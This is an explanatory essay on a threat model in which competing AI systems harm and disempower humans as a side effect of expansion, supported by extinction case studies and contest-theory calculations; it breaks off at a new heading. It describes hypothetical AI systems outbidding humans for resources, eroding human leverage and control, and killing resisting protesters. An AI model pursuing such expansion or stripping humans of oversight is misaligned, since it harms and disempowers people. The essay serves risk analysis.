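# How Competition Among AI Systems Could Harm and Disempower Humans as a Side Effect

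## What the threat model says

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have described several routes to catastrophe. In one, many capable AI systems, or the companies and states they run, compete with each other for energy, land, materials and influence. As they grow, they use up or spoil things that humans need, and by the time the damage is serious, humans no longer have the power to stop it. The systems harm humans without being hostile to them, much as builders who put houses on a marsh harm the birds that live there.

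The usual precedent for this threat is what humans have done to other species. In *Artificial Agency as a New Force in Global Environmental Change*, the biologist Rillig (2026) distinguishes direct human interventions in ecosystems, such as habitat conversion and overharvesting, from inadvertent ones (invasive species, pollution and climate change). Of these, only overharvesting targets the animals or plants themselves.

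A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a particular harm could come about. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Bales (2025) compares threat modeling to NASA's work before a space mission, when staff look for failures plausible enough to explore or guard against, without having to prove that any will happen. Bales calls a threat model conditional if it takes certain claims about the future as given and explores how catastrophe could follow. The argument about competing AI systems is conditional because it assumes a world that already contains several AI systems able to do most of what people do.

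Writers on AI call a world with several such powers multipolar, and a world that one power dominates unipolar. Bales also assumes a multipolar world, but one in which humans and human institutions still hold the power and no AI agent has insatiable goals. In this threat model, AI systems, or organisations they run, hold much of the power, and at least some of them keep expanding as long as they gain from it.

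### From competition to harm

The argument has five steps:

1. Several capable AI systems compete, as independent agents or as the management of firms and states.
2. Competition rewards expansion: whoever acquires more energy, hardware, land and influence is better placed in the next round.
3. Expansion uses up resources that humans need, or changes the environment they live in.
4. Humans have lost the means to stop it.
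5. Humans grow poor, lose their homes and livelihoods, or die.

The threat model does not depend on AI systems' inner states. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026), a game-theoretic study of bargaining between humans and AI, infers a system's preferences from what it reliably does and makes no claim about inner states. The same approach is enough for describing competition, since two purchasing programs can compete for the same power contract whether or not either has feelings about it.

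The harm to humans is a side effect, meaning a result that the actor neither seeks nor needs. When a trawler fishing for cod also kills dolphins in its net, the dolphins' deaths are a side effect, but the loss of cod isn't, because the captain needs to take the cod out of the sea even if he bears them no ill will. Similarly, if an AI-run company covers a valley with solar panels and the farmers there go hungry, their hunger is a side effect. The company needs the valley, but it would do just as well if the farmers found food elsewhere.

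Economists call some of these harms externalities, meaning costs that fall on others and are not included in the price paid by those who cause them. The research group AI Impacts gives an example in *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* (2024), where "x-risk" is short for existential risk. A company that switched to a less dangerous but more expensive pesticide would lose the market to a seller who still used the cheap one. AI could make the problem worse, since a company under this pressure would use it to look for pesticides that work better and also for ones whose harms are harder to trace.

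Competition can hurt humans even when prices include every cost. Mohseni points out that an AI able to outbid humans for land, energy and materials leaves them with less, without any war. A pollution tax, which adds a missing cost to a price, would not help people who already cannot afford that price.

So far this could describe an ordinary industrial economy, in which voters, courts and regulators have often stopped the damage. The threat model therefore depends heavily on the claim that humans can no longer do so. Mohseni identifies two sources of human leverage over AI: AI depends on something humans supply, or humans can impose losses on it that are large relative to what it can produce. While this leverage lasts, people who see their water supply failing can withhold labour or parts until things change. If humans lose it permanently, the result is disempowerment, humanity's lasting loss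 of the ability to shape its own future, whether or not anyone dies. The loss of leverage is fourth in the list but could happen much earlier, through years of ordinary delegation that nobody regarded as dangerous.

Each step needs its own evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies this rule to every route to catastrophe, because support for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway. If each of the five steps has an 80 per cent chance, given the steps before it, the whole chain has about a 33 per cent chance. At 50 per cent a step, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, and the paper gives no probability of extinction.

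### Poverty, lost control and extinction

The last step covers very different outcomes. In the mildest, humans become poorer relative to AI systems, though they may still be richer than they are today. Suppose that humans start with 95 per cent of all income and AI systems with 5 per cent, and that human income grows by 2 per cent a year and AI income by 20 per cent. After thirty years, humans earn about 80 per cent more than at the start, but their share of the total has fallen to about 13 per cent. The smaller share may matter little to them if they mostly want manufactured goods. It matters more if they want land, because they have to compete with AI systems for a limited supply.

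Sienicki and Sienicki define three graver endpoints. Human extinction means that all living members of *Homo sapiens* have disappeared. Irreversible civilisational collapse means that the ability to preserve or restore a viable human civilisation is permanently lost, though people may still be alive. Permanent human disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and cannot realistically regain it, though people may be healthy and materially comfortable. Any of these could count as an existential catastrophe, which Bales, following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A shrinking share of income does not count as one by itself.

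Permanent disempowerment and extinction require different evidence. An argument for permanent disempowerment must show that people have lost every way to regain control. Showing that they have handed decisions to machines is not enough, since they may still be able to overrule the machines, replace them or revise the arrangement through their institutions. An argument for extinction must show even more. Human populations live far apart and in different circumstances, and some would adapt even to an unprecedented disaster, so Sienicki and Sienicki ask for an explanation of why intervention, adaptation and plain survival would all fail.

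Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks people separate AI unemployment from AI extinction too sharply. In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (2026), she argues that if humans are unemployable, they are unlikely to be doing well as investors, political strategists or persuaders either. Humans would then lose power of every kind along with their wages, and AI agents with goals of their own would get their way, perhaps "in a trillion small familiar ways". Grace allows for exceptions, since an AI that cared about humans could leave them jobless but safe, and an AI set on extermination could kill people who still had jobs.

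The argument that humans would lose power is convincing, because much the same abilities win wages and elections, but the argument that they would then die out is weaker. Powerless people do not die out unless they run out of food, water or habitable land everywhere, so the case for extinction depends on the physical part of the causal chain.

### What rivalry adds

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts every future in which AI kills all or nearly all humans according to who intended the deaths: states, institutions, individuals, the AI itself, or nobody. Deaths that are a side effect of competition belong under "nobody". In the best-known alternative threat model, an AI seeks power and kills or subdues humans because they are in its way.

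An attacker tries to reach everyone and has reason to hide its plans. Expansion, by contrast, mostly happens in the open, harms whoever lives where it occurs, and may leave people undisturbed on land that no one wants. But surrendering does not stop it, and there may be no culprit to confront. Bales calls such harm systemic, meaning that it comes from the actions of many agents and from diffuse changes, without a single responsible agent or acute event.

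The boundary between unintended death and deliberate killing is less clear than the taxonomy suggests, because machines that are indifferent to humans can start killing them deliberately once humans resist. In Critch and Tsimerman's own story of unintended death, most people starve as solar panels and other infrastructure for machines replace farmland, but the machines also kill violent protesters as pests.

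A single AI that expands without rivals could do the same physical damage. A commenter on the online essay *But why would the AI kill us?* says that developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and incidentally kill a lot of people, and this applies even if there is only one AI. But a single AI can slow down without anyone overtaking it. If its waste heat or pollution damages machines, they are its own, so it has a reason to take that damage into account. And if it cares about humans even slightly, it can leave them a region and lose only what it would have gained from that region.

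Competition can put an AI-run state at a disadvantage if it is generous to its people. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, describes two hypothetical AI-run states whose humans no longer contribute much to the economy. One state devotes itself to meeting its people's every need. The other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology, so over time it grows more powerful and might take over its generous neighbour.

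Mohseni derives a formal version of this. Suppose that all AI systems care about humans to some degree and grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Whatever one system gives to humans also satisfies the others, so each can leave the giving to the rest. A single system that has resources but cares too little is then enough to push humans down to their pre-AI living standard or below it. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, find a similar imbalance among AI lineages, families of systems that share an origin and pass on their traits. A lineage that helps humans bears the full burden of helping, while its competitors share the benefits of a thriving human population. In their model, helping lasts only if humans direct enough of their support to the lineages that help, and only while the lineages still depend on that support. One well-meaning AI is therefore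 not enough to protect humans in a multipolar world, because every system with substantial resources has to hold back, either by choice or because something forces it to.

*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) concludes the opposite, that competition between several AIs will probably be safer for humans. The effects of different systems may cancel out, an AI may deal with its rivals before it turns on humans, and some AIs may block an extermination that would strengthen their opponents. These are reasonable hopes in the case of a deliberate attack, but such rivalry offers little protection from side effects. Two rivals that keep each other's armies in check still both build power plants, and the closer the contest, the less either can spare for anyone else. Rival AIs might also bid against each other for human help. Mohseni accepts that this would raise the human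 share, but only up to the value of what humans contribute, and that value falls to zero as AI systems stop needing them.

AI Impacts questions whether the harm would be so large, noting that it knows of no destructive contest between agents that ended in an existential catastrophe. Advanced AI might even ease some contests. For instance, better information about who is ahead can give competitors less reason to race. The doubt is fair for human history, but other species have suffered outcomes that bad, which is why the argument draws on the ecological record.

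### Where the argument comes from

The AI researcher Andrew Critch laid much of the groundwork in a 2021 online essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In its stories, AI leads to human extinction without any single person or machine being the cause. One story features a "production web", a network of automated companies that trade with each other and no longer need humans. Critch attributes the extinction to competitive pressure to produce, and argues that aligning or shutting down one system or company may not be enough to prevent it. The 2025 taxonomy, which Critch wrote with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, has a separate category for unintended extinction.

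In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned about evolvable AI, systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that AI systems and humans share resources, so an efficient self-replicating system will "sooner or later" divert some that are vital to human survival. Maarten Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat but thought the three had overstated how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered that regulators should not wait until the danger is obvious, because the possible outcomes include the collapse of society.

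No single work appears to combine rivalry between AI systems, harm to humans as a side effect, and the record of species that humans have harmed unintentionally, so the full argument has to draw on work on AI risk, ecology and economics. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) comes close. It describes natural selection among AIs, compares AIs to an invasive species and mentions the woolly mammoth and the Neanderthals, though it emphasizes harm that humans did deliberately. In ITPro's *Why risk analysts think AI now poses a serious threat to us all*, the AI researcher David Krueger points to the extinctions that followed as humans reshaped the Earth, but his comparison is between humans and AI and doesn't include competition among AIs. Rillig, writing from an ecological perspective, considers many interacting AI agents and a race between their makers for the market,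 but focuses on their effects on ecosystems.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used the extinction record to argue the other way in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023). They named three ways one species drives another extinct: competing for resources, hunting and over-consumption, and changing the climate or the other species' niche. They argued that none of these applied to AI at the time, since humans supply AI systems with energy, raw materials and chips. They allowed that a superintelligent AI might find humans a drain on resources if mining, shipping, power and chip-making all ran without people, but even then they pictured the AI deciding to kill humans.

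## How the growth of one species drives others extinct

Humans are a dominant species, meaning one whose numbers or activity change the conditions in which other species live. One measure of this dominance is biomass, the combined weight of living things. In *The global biomass of wild mammals* (2023), Greenspoon and colleagues estimated that humans weigh about 390 million tonnes in total, their domesticated mammals, mostly cattle, about 630 million, and wild mammals roughly 60 million, two-thirds of it in the sea. Humans therefore make up about 36 per cent of the world's mammals by weight, domesticated mammals 58 per cent and wild mammals 6 per cent.

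*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in 1850, roughly as much as humans and their livestock combined. Since then, the combined weight of humans and livestock has grown more than fivefold, while that of wild mammals has fallen by more than half. Humans and livestock gained several times the weight that wild mammals lost. Wild mammals therefore declined even though farming made the total weight of mammals much larger.

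### The main causes of decline

Conservation biologists usually count five "direct drivers", the human pressures that act on wildlife most immediately. IPBES, the international body that reviews biodiversity research for governments, ranked them in its 2019 *Global Assessment* by the damage they had done since 1970:

1. changes in land and sea use, such as clearing forest for crops
2. direct exploitation, which covers hunting, fishing, logging and gathering
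3. climate change
4. pollution
5. invasive alien species, which people carry to new places and which then harm the native wildlife

In the sea, exploitation came first, mostly because of fishing.

In *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, Jaureguiberry and colleagues (2022) checked this ranking by searching the literature for studies that compared the effects of different drivers and combining the results statistically. Land and sea use again came first and exploitation second, but pollution moved up to third. Climate change and invasive species had done significantly less damage than the top two. The ranking also depended on what researchers measured. For instance, climate change did more to alter which species live together than to shrink their populations.

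Land use comes first partly because of its scale. People have significantly altered about 75 per cent of the world's land, mainly for farming, cities and infrastructure, according to figures cited in *What is the evidence on indirect drivers of biodiversity loss worldwide?* The same paper gives the IPBES estimate that about 1 million animal and plant species face extinction. This estimate is an extrapolation, because biologists have never examined most species.

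The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) instead assesses species one at a time for its Red List. IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025) reports that 48,646 of the 172,620 species on the list were threatened in October 2025. Tierwelt's *Rote Liste* (2026) gives 50,633 of 180,090 after the update of 3 December 2026. The threatened share was 28 per cent both times, so most of the increase of about 2,000 threatened species comes from a longer list, not from more species coming into danger during those fourteen months.

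The same update included the first worldwide assessment of freshwater mussels, clams and snails. Of 5,586 species, 44 per cent are threatened and 4 per cent are already extinct, compared with 0.4 per cent of other freshwater animals. The greatest dangers are pollution and the removal of water, especially by farms. Farmers who draw down a river or let fertiliser run into it don't mean to harm the mussels, and few know the mussels are there.

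Bellard, Marino and Courchamp (2022), in *Ranking threats to biodiversity and why it doesn't matter*, warn that such rankings have little practical use in conservation and might even mislead policymakers. One difficulty is that the drivers reinforce each other. Clearing a forest makes it easier for foreign species to move in and removes the places where native animals could hide from them. A ranking describes the mix of pressures across the world, but it usually can't identify a single cause for the loss of a particular frog species.

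### Deliberate killing and harm in passing

A bystander species suffers from another species' activity without being its target or its rival. People have targeted other species, occasionally to get rid of them. The government of Tasmania, for example, paid a bounty for each dead thylacine, a striped marsupial predator that farmers blamed for killing sheep. More often, people wanted the animal itself. Sailors and fur hunters killed Steller's sea cow for its meat, and it was gone within about thirty years of its discovery in 1741.

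Many recorded extinctions were unintended side effects of human activity. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* lists invasive species as a cause of extinction for 261 of 782 extinct animal species and 39 of 153 extinct plants, ahead of hunting, harvesting and agriculture. The figures come from a 2019 count by Blackburn, Bellard and Ricciardi, who found that invasive species contributed to about 33 per cent of the animal extinctions, and hunting and harvesting to about 19 per cent. Invasive predators such as rats and cats kill on purpose, but the people who brought them ashore were not trying to exterminate the local birds.

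The 19 per cent is only a rough guide to deliberate killing. The IUCN's category for hunting and harvesting also includes logging and accidental catches, which inflates the figure, but the figure may also miss some hunting, because many extinctions have no established cause. Such shares can also depend heavily on the method. *The Link Between Invasive Alien Species and Extinction* (Peh and Bird, 2026) describes a case in which a second team reanalysed the same extinction data and raised the share linked to invasive species from 2 to 25 per cent. The paper's own review of 981 recorded extinctions found that invasive species were the only cause in 9 per cent and a confirmed, likely or possible contributor in another 26 per cent. The factor that most often accompanied invasive species was hunting, logging and similar uses, which means that many of the lost species were both exploited deliberately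 and harmed incidentally.

Deliberate harvesting looks more important among species that are in danger now. Maxwell and colleagues (2016), in *The ravages of guns, nets and bulldozers*, examined 8,688 threatened or near-threatened species and found that overexploitation affected 72 per cent of them and agriculture 62 per cent. But overexploitation includes logging, which affected more than 4,000 species, and loggers don't intend to harm the beetles and owls that live in the trees they cut. The claim that humans mostly endanger other species unintentionally is therefore well supported for recorded extinctions and for land clearing and pollution today, but hunting and fishing are not minor threats.

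Invasive species mostly kill natives by eating them, and rarely by outcompeting them. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* covers bird species and subspecies lost since 1500. Invasive species had harmed 117 of them by predation, 31 by degrading their habitat, 29 through disease and only 6 through competition. Peh and Bird report the same imbalance more generally, but add that nobody knows whether competition causes fewer extinctions or just takes longer to do so. Either way, invasive species are weak evidence that a newcomer wipes out others by outcompeting them for resources. Land clearing is a better precedent for the argument about AI, because humans take over the space in which other species live and feed.

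Some bystander species died out because people tried to fix an earlier mistake. People had brought the giant African land snail to several Pacific islands, where it became a pest, so officials introduced the rosy wolfsnail to eat it. The wolfsnail also ate the small native *Partula* tree snails. According to Peh and Bird, in less than ten years it eradicated 51 species found nowhere else.

When people kill a species deliberately, they can decide to stop. Commercial whalers devastated the sei whale, mostly between the 1950s and 1970s, and hunting ended across most of its range in the 1970s. *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery* (Nitnaware, 2026) reports that the number of mature animals has since grown from about 15,000 to about 45,000. The population may still be 50 to 70 per cent below its 1956 level, and the remaining dangers are ship collisions,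 fishing gear and swallowed plastic. There is no equivalent of the whaling ban for these dangers, because ships, nets and packaging all serve other purposes.

### How the causes have shifted

*Unpacking the extinction crisis* (Saban and Wiens, 2025) examines plant and animal extinctions over the last 500 years. Extinction rates rose over the whole period but generally declined in the last hundred years. Most extinctions happened on islands, where they were most often linked to invasive species. On continents, habitat loss was the main cause, and it is also the main current threat.

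The analysis covered 912 extinct species. Nearly two-thirds lived only on islands, and Hawaii accounted for almost a quarter of the island losses, according to Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025). Three-quarters of the continental extinctions were in rivers and lakes. Over time, extinctions from overharvesting and invasive species became less common, while those from habitat loss became more common. Mongabay reports that extinctions linked to climate change have also increased over time, but that the last 200 years show no clear signal. Stolte's *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (2025) likewise reports no evidence of an increase over those 200 years.

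Saban and Wiens also compared past extinctions with the IUCN's current threat levels for about 163,000 species. Groups that had lost many species were not reliably the ones most at risk now. They therefore caution against projecting past extinctions into the future, as many forecasts of a mass extinction do. *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* (Wiens and Saban, 2025) counts 102 genera (groups of closely related species) lost in 500 years, most of them mammals or birds.

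Wiens partly credits conservation work for the slowdown. Mongabay suggests that humanity has already "scoured the most vulnerable corners of the planet", so the species easiest to wipe out are already gone. Some of the slowdown may also come from poor records, since biologists have formally assessed only about 7.5 per cent of known plant and animal species.

The University of Vienna's *Shining a Light on "Dark Extinctions"* describes a comment arguing that known extinctions are only a small part of the total and that many human-caused losses never reach the Red List. Land snails leave unusually good evidence of such losses because their shells can survive in soil for centuries, which lets researchers identify species that vanished before any scientist had described them. The University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *Island land snails' extinction rates as high as 80% or more* describes a pattern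 in which deforestation and the effects of introduced species begin with the first human arrivals and become much worse after Western colonization. The IUCN also starts its count in 1500, and Matthews (2026) notes in *Emergent patterns of island biodiversity* that humans had already caused numerous extinctions on islands by then. Bellard and colleagues estimate that prehistoric losses probably included as many as 400 species of birds alone.

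For the AI threat model, the change in the causes of extinction matters more than the change in rates. Present threats to wildlife resemble the AI scenario more than past extinctions do, because habitat loss is now the leading danger. A forest bird whose forest has become a soy field is a fairly close analogy for a person displaced by solar farms, while an island bird killed by rats is a poor one. But most of the species threatened by habitat loss are still alive, and forecasts that many will die out depend partly on a formula.

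### From lost land to lost species

Ecologists have long known that larger areas hold more species, though not in proportion to their size. The usual formula for this is the species-area relation:

S = cA^z

Here S is the number of species and A is the area. The constant c depends on the region and on the kind of organism, and z measures how quickly the number of species rises with area. To estimate the effect of habitat loss, ecologists divide the formula for the remaining area by the formula for the original area. The constant c cancels out, which leaves the share of species that should survive:

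S_new / S_old = (A_new / A_old)^z

Suppose that z is 0.25, a common value for islands, and that people clear 90 per cent of a forest. The remaining area is 0.1 of the original, and 0.1^0.25 is about 0.56. So 56 per cent of the species should survive and 44 per cent should eventually disappear. The result depends heavily on z:

| Habitat lost | Species lost if z = 0.15 | Species lost if z = 0.25 | Species lost if z = 0.35 |
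|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 16% | 22% |
| 90% | 29% | 44% | 55% |
| 99% | 50% | 68% | 80% |

Clearing the same area removes more species when less habitat remains. At z = 0.25, clearing the first half of a forest removes 16 per cent of its species. Clearing another 9 per cent of the original area, from 90 to 99 per cent, removes about a quarter of the original species.

Pimm and Askins tested the formula on the forests of eastern North America in *Forest losses predict bird extinctions in eastern North America* (1995). Settlers had cleared about half of the forest at the low point. Most of the region's forest birds also lived elsewhere and could not go extinct through losses there, so only a handful of species died out, which had seemed to count against the method. About 28 species depended on these forests. The formula predicts that 16 per cent of them, between four and five, would go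 extinct, and four had disappeared. The match is impressive but not conclusive, because hunters had also killed enormous numbers of one of the four, the passenger pigeon.

In 2011 the ecologists Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell argued in *Species–area relationships always overestimate extinction rates from habitat loss* that the method is biased. A surveyor can count a species after finding one individual, which usually takes a much smaller area than people would have to destroy to make the species extinct, since they would have to destroy every place where it lives. If a warbler nests all over a forest, for example, a surveyor might find it in the first hectare, but loggers would have to clear nearly the whole forest to get rid of it. Running the curve backwards treats these two areas as equal. He and Hubbell calculated that this could inflate estimated extinction rates by as much as 160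 per cent.

Defenders of the formula reply that He and Hubbell's alternative counts only species that lose their whole range at the moment of clearing, and leaves out those that survive for a time in fragments too small to support them. Part of the disagreement is therefore about when to count extinctions, and the bias shrinks if many of the survivors die out later. The number that will do so probably varies from place to place.

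### Extinctions that come later

Ecologists use the term extinction debt for species that are still alive but will die out because of past damage. A small population may last for decades before a drought, a disease or a run of bad breeding years wipes it out. *Rates of species loss from Amazonian forest fragments* (Ferraz et al., 2003) tracked birds in patches of Amazon forest that ranchers had cut off from the rest, and estimated that a 100-hectare patch loses half of its understorey bird species in less than fifteen years. These losses were local, as the species still lived elsewhere.

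Other organisms take much longer to die out. Peh and Bird write that it may take a species many generations, or even centuries. Plants seem especially slow, because trees can live for hundreds of years and seeds can survive in the soil. This may be why biologists have recorded so few plant extinctions from invasive species, even in well-studied places such as New Zealand.

Habitat destruction can drive extinct even the species that do best in undisturbed habitat. *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt* (Tilman et al., 1994) models species that compete for sites, where the best competitors are the worst at spreading to new ones. When the model removes sites at random, the best competitors die out first because they can no longer reach enough of the remaining sites. The result depends on that trade-off, which does not hold for every group of species, but it shows that the traits that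 made a species successful may not protect it when conditions change.

A delay leaves time to repair the damage, and people have saved some species by restoring their habitat. But whoever clears the land may see no loss, because the last animals may die generations later.

A species can also die out because another species it depends on has disappeared. Haast's eagle, the largest eagle known, hunted moas, the giant flightless birds of New Zealand. Polynesian settlers killed off the moas for food, and the eagle, which probably could not live on smaller prey, died out too. *Species Coextinctions and the Biodiversity Crisis* (Koh et al., 2004) estimated that about 200 dependent species, such as parasites, pollinators and plant-eating insects, had already vanished with their hosts, and that another 6,300 were in danger because their hosts were. These estimates come from models, since few people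 check what happened to the species that depended on an extinct one.

### Two bystanders: the vulture and the vaquita

In the 1980s, tens of millions of vultures lived in India, where they ate the carcasses of cattle that Hindu owners do not eat. In the 1990s, they began to die from diclofenac, a painkiller that people also take. After its patent expired, competing manufacturers sold cheap versions, and farmers and vets started giving it to sick livestock. Some animals died soon after treatment, with the drug still in their tissues, and vultures that fed on them died of kidney failure within days.

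*Diclofenac residues as the cause of vulture population decline in Pakistan* (Oaks et al., 2004) showed that the vultures were dying from a drug given to livestock. Among the dead vultures examined, all 25 that had died of kidney failure had diclofenac in their bodies, and none of 13 that had died of other causes did. Captive vultures that ate meat from treated animals also died of kidney failure.

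Even a small share of poisoned carcasses could kill many vultures, because dozens of birds may share one carcass and each bird eats from many carcasses in a year. Green and colleagues calculated in 2004 that the observed decline could occur if only 1 in 760 to 1 in 130 carcasses contained a lethal dose. Vultures raise at most one chick a year, so they could not make up the losses. By 2007 India's white-rumped vulture population had fallen by 99.9 per cent, and the combined population of two related species had fallen by about 97 per cent.

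India, Pakistan and Nepal banned the veterinary use of diclofenac in 2006. The ban was fairly cheap because a safe substitute, meloxicam, was available, but some farmers kept using versions of diclofenac meant for people. The vultures' decline slowed, but their numbers remain far below what they once were. Their loss also led to human deaths, an externality of the trade in diclofenac. *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse* (Frank and Sudarshan, 2024) compared Indian districts that suited vultures with districts that did not, and found that human death rates rose by more than 4 per cent where the birds had vanished. That amounts to about 100,000 extra deaths a year between 2000 and 2005. Rotting carcasses probably polluted the water and fed packs of stray dogs, which spread rabies.

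The vaquita, a small porpoise, lives only in the northern end of Mexico's Gulf of California. Fishers there catch shrimp and fish with gillnets, walls of fine mesh that trap fish by the gills. One of the fish they catch is the totoaba, whose swim bladder sells for very high prices in China. Vaquitas are about as large as totoabas, so they get caught in the same nets and drown because they can't come up to breathe.

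In the 1990s, boats from a single Mexican port were already killing vaquitas faster than the porpoises could reproduce. D'Agrosa and colleagues (2000) estimated in *Vaquita bycatch in Mexico's artisanal gillnet fisheries* that these boats killed about 39 a year. A 1997 survey put the whole population at 567, which could grow by perhaps 4 per cent a year, or about 23 animals, because porpoises breed slowly. The illegal totoaba trade boomed from about 2011, and the vaquita population then fell by as much as half in a single year. Surveys since 2023 have found roughly ten vaquitas. The totoaba, the fish that the fishers are trying to catch, is in a less serious category on the Red List than the vaquita.

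Nobody knew that diclofenac killed vultures until millions had died, but once scientists found the cause, governments could act at little expense. Biologists have known for decades that gillnets kill vaquitas. Mexico banned most gillnets in the area in 2015 and made the ban permanent in 2017, yet illegal fishing continued because it was profitable and the authorities did not reliably enforce the law. The vaquita is still biologically able to survive. Robinson and colleagues (2022) used its genome to simulate the next fifty years and found that it died out in only 6 per cent of runs if deaths in nets stopped completely, but in more than half if those deaths fell by 80 per cent.

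### Organisms that changed the air

Much simpler organisms have altered the whole planet. Microbes called cyanobacteria photosynthesize, using sunlight to split water and releasing oxygen as waste. About 2.4 billion years ago, this oxygen began to build up in the atmosphere. It poisoned many of the microbes alive at the time, whose descendants now survive in places without oxygen, such as deep mud and animal guts. Oxygen also destroys methane, a strong greenhouse gas. Kopp and colleagues proposed in 2005 that the loss of methane froze almost the entire Earth. If so, the cyanobacteria also made the climate much worse for themselves. This event is often called a mass extinction, but scientists have inferred that from chemistry. They don't know how many kinds of microbe died out, because microbes from that time left few fossils.

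Fossils give better evidence for the Late Devonian, about 372 million years ago, when many marine animals died out and the great reefs collapsed. Forests had recently spread over the land for the first time. In *Terrestrial-marine teleconnections in the Devonian* (1998), Algeo and Scheckler argued that the two events were connected. In their account, deep roots broke up rock and released nutrients, which rivers carried to the sea. Algae bloomed, died and rotted, which used up the oxygen in the water. Faster weathering of rock and the burial of dead plants also took carbon dioxide out of the air, which cooled the climate. Smart and colleagues later found pulses of phosphorus, a key nutrient, in ancient lake beds in Greenland and Scotland, as the hypothesis predicts.

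Other geologists blame volcanic eruptions in Siberia for much of the extinction, and both causes may have contributed. If Algeo and Scheckler are right, the trees killed corals and fish they had never competed with for light, food or space, entirely by increasing the nutrients that ran off the land and removing carbon dioxide from the air.

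## Why rivals do damage that none of them wants

A species can do enormous damage just by growing, as the first forests may have done to the Devonian seas. Rivalry can add to the damage, because rivals put extra effort into outdoing each other, and that effort can also harm bystanders. A rival that holds back risks losing ground to those that don't. AI Impacts calls situations in which agents push each other into outcomes they would all rather avoid "destructive multi-agent dynamics".

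### A contest for a fixed prize

Economists study these traps with models of contests. Corchón's *The theory of contests* contrasts contests with trade. Traders exchange property whose ownership is clear, while contestants fight over who gets it, for example by hiring lobbyists or raising armies.

The following model is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that n rivals compete for a prize worth V, such as a region's supply of electricity. Each unit of effort costs 1, and the rivals share the prize in proportion to their effort. If rival i makes an effort of x_i and everyone's effort adds up to X, rival i keeps

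V·x_i/X − x_i

Extra effort wins a larger share, but each added unit wins less than the last. A rival stops adding effort when one more unit would win exactly what it costs:

V(X − x_i)/X² = 1

When all rivals are alike, X is n times x_i, and solving the equation gives the total effort:

X = V(n − 1)/n

For a prize of 100, the results are:

| Rivals | Each spends | All spend together | Each keeps |
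|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22 | 67 | 11 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

When ten rivals compete for a prize worth 100, each wins 10 and spends 9 of it. Each would still win 10 if they all spent only 1, but an agreement to spend less is hard to keep because a rival can gain by breaking it. Suppose two rivals compete for the same prize and agree to spend 10 each instead of 25. Each wins 50 and keeps 40. If one secretly raises its spending to about 22, it wins 68 and keeps about 47.

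Suppose each unit of effort does 1 unit of damage to bystanders, perhaps by taking water out of their river. The damage then equals the total effort, so it rises from 50 with two rivals to 90 with ten. Most of the increase comes from the first few rivals, and going from ten to a hundred adds only 9. Raising the prize, however, can increase the damage without limit, both directly and by attracting more rivals. If each rival could earn 4 elsewhere, a prize of 100 attracts five rivals and a prize of 400 attracts ten, so the damage rises from 80 to 360.

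These figures depend on how strongly effort affects the shares. If rivals divide the prize in proportion to the square root of their effort, total spending is half as much under Corchón's general formula. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives the same result when shares stay proportional to effort but costs rise with the square of effort. Rivals then waste less of the prize, but their combined effort still grows as more of them join, and so does any damage that depends on effort.

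AI could intensify competition without adding competitors. In an example from AI Impacts, companies have some room to treat their workers well when shoppers don't compare prices closely. If AI tools always find the cheapest seller, companies may lose that room, and many workers would be worse off while shoppers saved very little.

### When only one rival holds back

Suppose that one of two rivals, A, starts to treat the damage as its own cost, so each unit of effort costs it 2 instead of 1. Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation*, give a formula for contests with unequal costs. For a prize of 100, it leads to these results, where "keeps" means what a rival has left after paying for its own effort:

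| Who counts the damage | A wins | B wins | A keeps | B keeps | Damage to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Only A | 33 | 67 | 22 | 44 | 33 |
| Both | 50 | 50 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 25 |

A's restraint helps the bystanders, whose losses fall by a third. B even eases off slightly because it faces a weaker opponent. But A's share of the prize drops from a half to a third, and if it faced two careless rivals instead of one, it would do best to drop out. The lost share matters most if next year's effort depends on this year's winnings, because A would then fall further behind each year.

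If both rivals take the damage into account, it falls by half and their shares stay equal, which neither rival could achieve alone. A tax of 1 on each unit of effort would have the same effect. After paying the tax, each rival would keep 25, the same as before, and the tax would raise 25, enough to compensate the bystanders in full.

### Races between AI companies

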